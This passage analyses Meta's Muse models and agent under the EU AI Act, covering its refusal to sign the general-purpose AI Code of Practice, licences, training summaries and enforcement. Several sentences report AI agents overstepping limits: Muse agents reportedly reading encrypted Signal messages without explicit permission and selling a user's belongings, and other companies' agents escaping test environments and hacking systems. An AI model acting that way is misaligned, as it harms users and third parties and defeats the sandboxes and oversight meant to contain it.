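Meta followed with open releases within months. According to Hugging Face (2026), it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants rights worldwide, including in the EU. On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a "Muse Model License with limited commercial terms" that lets many developers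 use the model free of charge, and mentions no EU exclusion. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the Dutch company Nebius is one of the model's hosts. The old Llama clause would have denied a licence to a Dutch company, so European developers can probably use the model, although the announcement does not set out the licence's full terms. Availability in the EU would not by itself show that those terms meet the AI Act's open-source exemption.

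The Muse agent took longer to arrive. It runs on Muse Spark and went on sale in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). It launched in Britain in late November. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reported that Meta had first revised its terms of use in talks with the British competition authority and made a voluntary monitoring commitment to the data regulator. The EU launch came less than two weeks after that report. In 2024, Meta had planned to give Britain models that EU developers would not get at all.

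Schock (2026) reported in *Meta Muse* that the European Commission had not approved the EU launch, though it had confirmed in late November that Meta had announced it. The agent is available to adults through its own app, the web and WhatsApp. Meta plans to bring it to its AI glasses in the coming months, according to a summary on Skyreader's *Meet Muse* (2026).

The launch raises new GDPR questions because the agent can act on personal data in other services. Meta says that each user's agent runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, that Meta's other services do not hold the information and logins stored there, and that users approve important actions. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse in the EU*, doubted that such controls help people who do not understand what they are permitting. He described a user whose agent sold his belongings on Facebook Marketplace and arranged for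 the buyer to collect them from his home, though the user had not fully realised he had allowed this. He also cited a Reuters report that agents had used technical workarounds to read encrypted messages in apps such as Signal without explicit permission. If the report is accurate, it also raises a GDPR problem over the data of the people who sent those messages, who never agreed to use Muse.

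## Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice, and what followed

The dispute over the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice falls under the AI Act alone. It began while independent experts were still writing the Code. According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Meta had already complained that the European Commission's work on general-purpose AI stifled innovation.

The drafts asked the most of companies with the largest models. The first draft, from November 2024, called for independent experts to test models with systemic risk before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to such models. By July, the experts writing the code had cut those 16 to ten but kept the outside testing.

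On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code's final text appeared, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign it (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote. He claimed that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that this over-reach would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build on it.

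He cited European businesses to support the prediction. LatestLY's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI code of practice* reports that more than 40 of Europe's largest companies had asked the Commission in a letter earlier that month to "Stop the Clock" on implementation. The letter shows that European companies also found the timetable too tight. It doesn't support the claim that the Code exceeds the Act, because a delay wouldn't change any of the measures. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but not the duties for general-purpose models.

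Kaplan gave no example of legal uncertainty. The Act is vaguer than the Code, and it binds Meta whether or not Meta signs. The Code also uses imprecise words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and a company that signs it invites the Commission to check its promises one by one. But by refusing, Meta gave up the more detailed text and has to work out for itself what the AI Office will accept.

Events since 2025 do not fit well with the prediction about Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code and kept releasing leading models in the EU. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the Dublin research lab AIAL, lists the training summaries that the Act requires for models on the EU market, including those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The Code may still have delayed some products or made them more expensive, which the list would not show.

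### Does the Code go beyond the AI Act?

Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, so the comparison below checks his claim against the text. It covers four places where the Code is more demanding than the wording of Articles 53 and 55.

| Subject | AI Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| Model evaluation | State-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Independent outside evaluators as well, with two exceptions |
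| Copyright | A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Technical safeguards against infringing outputs, among other steps |
| Publication | A summary of the training content | Also summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The incident rules mostly add detail to the Act's requirement to report serious incidents without "undue delay". Under the safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights rules. The cybersecurity rule arguably goes further than the Act, whose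 definition of a serious incident covers the other harms on this list but does not mention the theft of weights.

Meta has a better case on outside evaluation. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate its model but does not specify who must do the testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code requires qualified independent evaluators unless the company has shown that the model is as safe as an existing one, or cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards.

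This duty is new if one reads only Article 55. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions independent external testing, but only "as appropriate" and as an alternative to internal testing. Defenders of the Code can argue that a state-of-the-art evaluation needs outsiders because a company has an interest in passing its own tests. That is a reasonable reading of Article 55, but not the only one.

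The copyright measure raises a similar question. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law, and the only element it spells out is respect for rightsholders' refusals of text and data mining, which concerns training data. The Code's copyright chapter also covers outputs. Signatories promise appropriate and proportionate safeguards to stop a model from unlawfully reproducing protected training content, and they must forbid infringing uses in their terms. A general duty to have a copyright policy can plausibly include outputs, since reproducing a protected text may infringe copyright, but it does not obviously require a particular kind of safeguard. The difference matters for a company that publishes weights, because users can remove many safeguards once they have the model.

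Meta's "far beyond" is therefore an exaggeration, because the Code mostly fills in the Act and arguably adds duties at a few points. A voluntary document can also go beyond the legal minimum. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter said it specifies "a way of complying" with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Meta's objection is stronger if the AI Office treats the Code as the minimum for everyone. The Commission encouraged that worry by calling the Code the benchmark for demonstrating compliance, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice for general-purpose AI* (2025) reported.

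### What other companies chose

The European Commission says companies that refuse to sign the Code must demonstrate compliance in other ways, and Kroet reported that these companies will face more inspections.

Most of Meta's main competitors signed. By the day Meta refused, OpenAI and Mistral had announced that they would sign, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, indicated within days that Microsoft probably would too. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories of the whole Code. Meta, Nvidia, DeepSeek and ByteDance are not on the list.

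Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, The Standard reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The company said it supported AI safety but criticised the copyright provisions as over-reach.

Meta could also have signed only part of the Code, because the Commission had made clear before Kaplan's statement that signatories could opt out of individual chapters. If Meta objected only to outside evaluators, it could have signed the transparency and copyright chapters, and if it objected only to the copyright measures, it could have followed xAI. Its refusal to sign any of the three chapters suggests that it either objected to each one or opposed the Code in principle. Kaplan's general wording fits both explanations.

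### Why Meta signed the transparency code

A year later Meta signed a different code. On 28 July 2026 Markus Reinisch, its vice-president of public policy for Europe, confirmed that Meta would join the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. This code supports Article 50 of the AI Act, which has required companies to mark and label AI-generated material since 2 August 2026.

Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, wrote that people need tools to recognise AI-generated media as it becomes more photorealistic. He presented the signature as continuing Meta's cooperation with other companies on technical standards and the work it began in February 2024, when it announced its approach to labelling such content.

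He also warned that a growing number of labels and disclosures could overwhelm people and add "regulatory complexity for providers". He wanted the rules to stay practical and to work across different companies' systems. Google had signed four days earlier with a similar warning, according to PPC Land (2026).

Complying with the code takes real technical work. Signatories must combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark for images, audio and video. They must also watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens and offer a free tool for detecting their marks. But much of this builds on what Meta was already doing. The company belonged to an industry group on content provenance and had released a research demo of a tool that detects images made with Meta AI.

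Signing also has a practical advantage, because a company that meets Article 50 in its own way has to prove that its methods are adequate, and authorities in different member states may assess them separately. A company that refuses the general-purpose code does not face separate assessments, because only the AI Office enforces Chapter V. The advantage of signing is smaller for tools built into Facebook and Instagram, which the AI Office has supervised since the summer of 2026.

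Meta could consistently refuse one code and sign the other because they cover different duties. The code it refused covers model documentation, copyright and testing for systemic risk, while the one it signed covers marks on the model's output. A company can accept those marks and still reject outside evaluators. The 2026 signature is therefore not evidence that Meta meets Articles 53 and 55.

### What the Act requires for the Muse models

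The August 2027 deadline for older models does not cover Muse Spark, which became available in the EU in April 2026, or the image generator Muse Image, which followed on 7 July. In its training summaries, Meta names its Irish subsidiary, Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, as the provider, so Meta does not have to appoint an EU representative.

The open-source exemption does not cover Muse Spark, because Meta kept its weights closed. Muse Glimmer probably qualifies, provided it poses no systemic risk and Meta does not make money from access to it. Muse Spark Open is less likely to qualify because of the commercial terms in its licence.

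Press coverage has sometimes overstated the importance of publishing a model's weights. When Meta released its most capable model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that a decision to publish its weights would determine Meta's obligations under the Act. The decision would do so only if the model posed no systemic risk, as she had pointed out a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

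Neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether the Muse models belong in the systemic-risk category. Meta's disclosures make it likely for the larger ones. In its summary for Muse Spark, Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, of images and video, and of audio. If these are separate quantities, the total is at least 30 trillion tokens. By the same approximation as for Llama 3.1 405B, a model then needs only about 56 billion active parameters to reach the systemic-risk threshold:

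6 × (5.6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^25

If the three quantities overlap completely, the figure rises to about 170 billion. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and in many large models they are only a fraction of the total. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters in total, but without the number of active ones, the calculation cannot show whether the model crosses the threshold. It would be unusual for a leading model to stay below it.

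Meta would find it hard to argue that its newest models are not among the most advanced, given how it has promoted them. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, called Muse Spark 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Meta says Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work.

### Meta's own means of compliance

Because Meta refused to sign the Code, its own documents matter more as evidence of how it manages AI risks. On the day it unveiled Muse Spark, Meta published a revised safety framework, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control over AI.

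Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes and how a model might help cause them. Staff test the model, usually before adding safeguards, and two senior executives assign it to one of three risk levels. If the level is "high" or "critical", Meta may release the model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta promises to publish a report with each frontier model, whether or not it publishes the weights. The report covers the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for release. On this point Meta promises at least as much as the Code, which requires only summaries, and only where they are needed.

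In other parts of its framework, Meta commits to less than the Code requires. It involves outside experts "where appropriate", whereas the Code requires independent evaluation by default. It reports critical incidents "as appropriate", without the Code's deadlines. The framework also omits harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that need particular attention under the Code, although one of its cybersecurity scenarios covers large-scale fraud and scams.

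The scope is narrower because Meta includes only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Harm that builds up gradually can fail the last criterion, and Meta says it handles such cases through other processes. The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. Meta would therefore need to show the AI Office how its other processes cover the risks that its criteria exclude.

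Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office has to enforce the law using definitions that developers partly write themselves, including what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing. Meta's conclusions about Muse Spark depend on such choices. The company reported strong safeguards in every category it measured and found that the model lacked the autonomy to pose loss-of-control risks.

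Meta's clearest public evidence of compliance is its training summaries, which its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* presents as reports under Article 53. AIAL gives the summaries for Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer a C each for transparency and a D+ each for usefulness. Several of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 5, received the same grades, and GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+. Much smaller developers did far better. The French company Pleias got an A+ in both categories for one of its summaries.

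The grades are weak because Meta left out information it was asked for. The European Commission expects providers to list all large publicly available datasets, but Meta names none. Asked for the most important websites it crawled, Meta refers readers to a page about its web crawlers. It gives almost the same answer when asked how it respected rightsholders' refusals, right after answering "No" when asked whether it signed the Code. A company that did not sign needs to explain its own method here. Meta may have given the AI Office a fuller copyright policy privately, since the Act does not require it to publish the whole policy.

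Signing the code has been a poor guide to whether a company publishes the training-data summaries the AI Act requires. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google, both signatories, had still not published any in March 2026. In July, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* (Maynard) found summaries from Meta, OpenAI and Google but none from Anthropic or Mistral, which published theirs later. AIAL still lists 46 models whose summaries it could not find, many of them from signatories and none from Meta. However, Meta has released fewer models than Google in this period, which makes it easier to publish a summary for each one.

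### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed what the office expected companies to have done by then. He wrote that a provider should have signed the Code or be "complying with its three chapters another way". The wording is his, not the AI Office's, but it describes Meta's objection that a voluntary text sets the standard for companies that rejected it.

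Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests had two tracks (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On safety, the Commission wrote to some developers of the most advanced models to ask how they protect models from theft, monitor use after release, and respond to outside safety recommendations, and how much access they give to external evaluators. The last question concerns the measure where the Code most clearly goes further than the wording of Article 55. A request for information does not create a duty, but the AI Office evidently considers outside evaluation relevant to compliance with the Act.

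The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had either failed to publish a training summary or left informal questions about copyright unanswered. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

It is not publicly known whether Meta received a request on either track. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked. Meta had already published summaries for Muse Spark and Muse Image, so a copyright request would probably mean it had not answered the informal questions. On safety, Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some.

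The first formal investigations are likely to concern companies other than Meta. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. They had also signed the Code, so signing does not protect a company from investigation after a serious incident.

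If the Commission did fine Meta, the 3% limit would apply to its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion:

0.03 × $201 billion ≈ $6.0 billion

A fine imposed in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026. Meta took in $56.31 billion in the first quarter of that year, according to PPC Land, and four quarters at that level would raise the maximum to about $6.8 billion. Both maximums would apply only if the Commission counts the whole group's revenue, not only the Irish subsidiary's.
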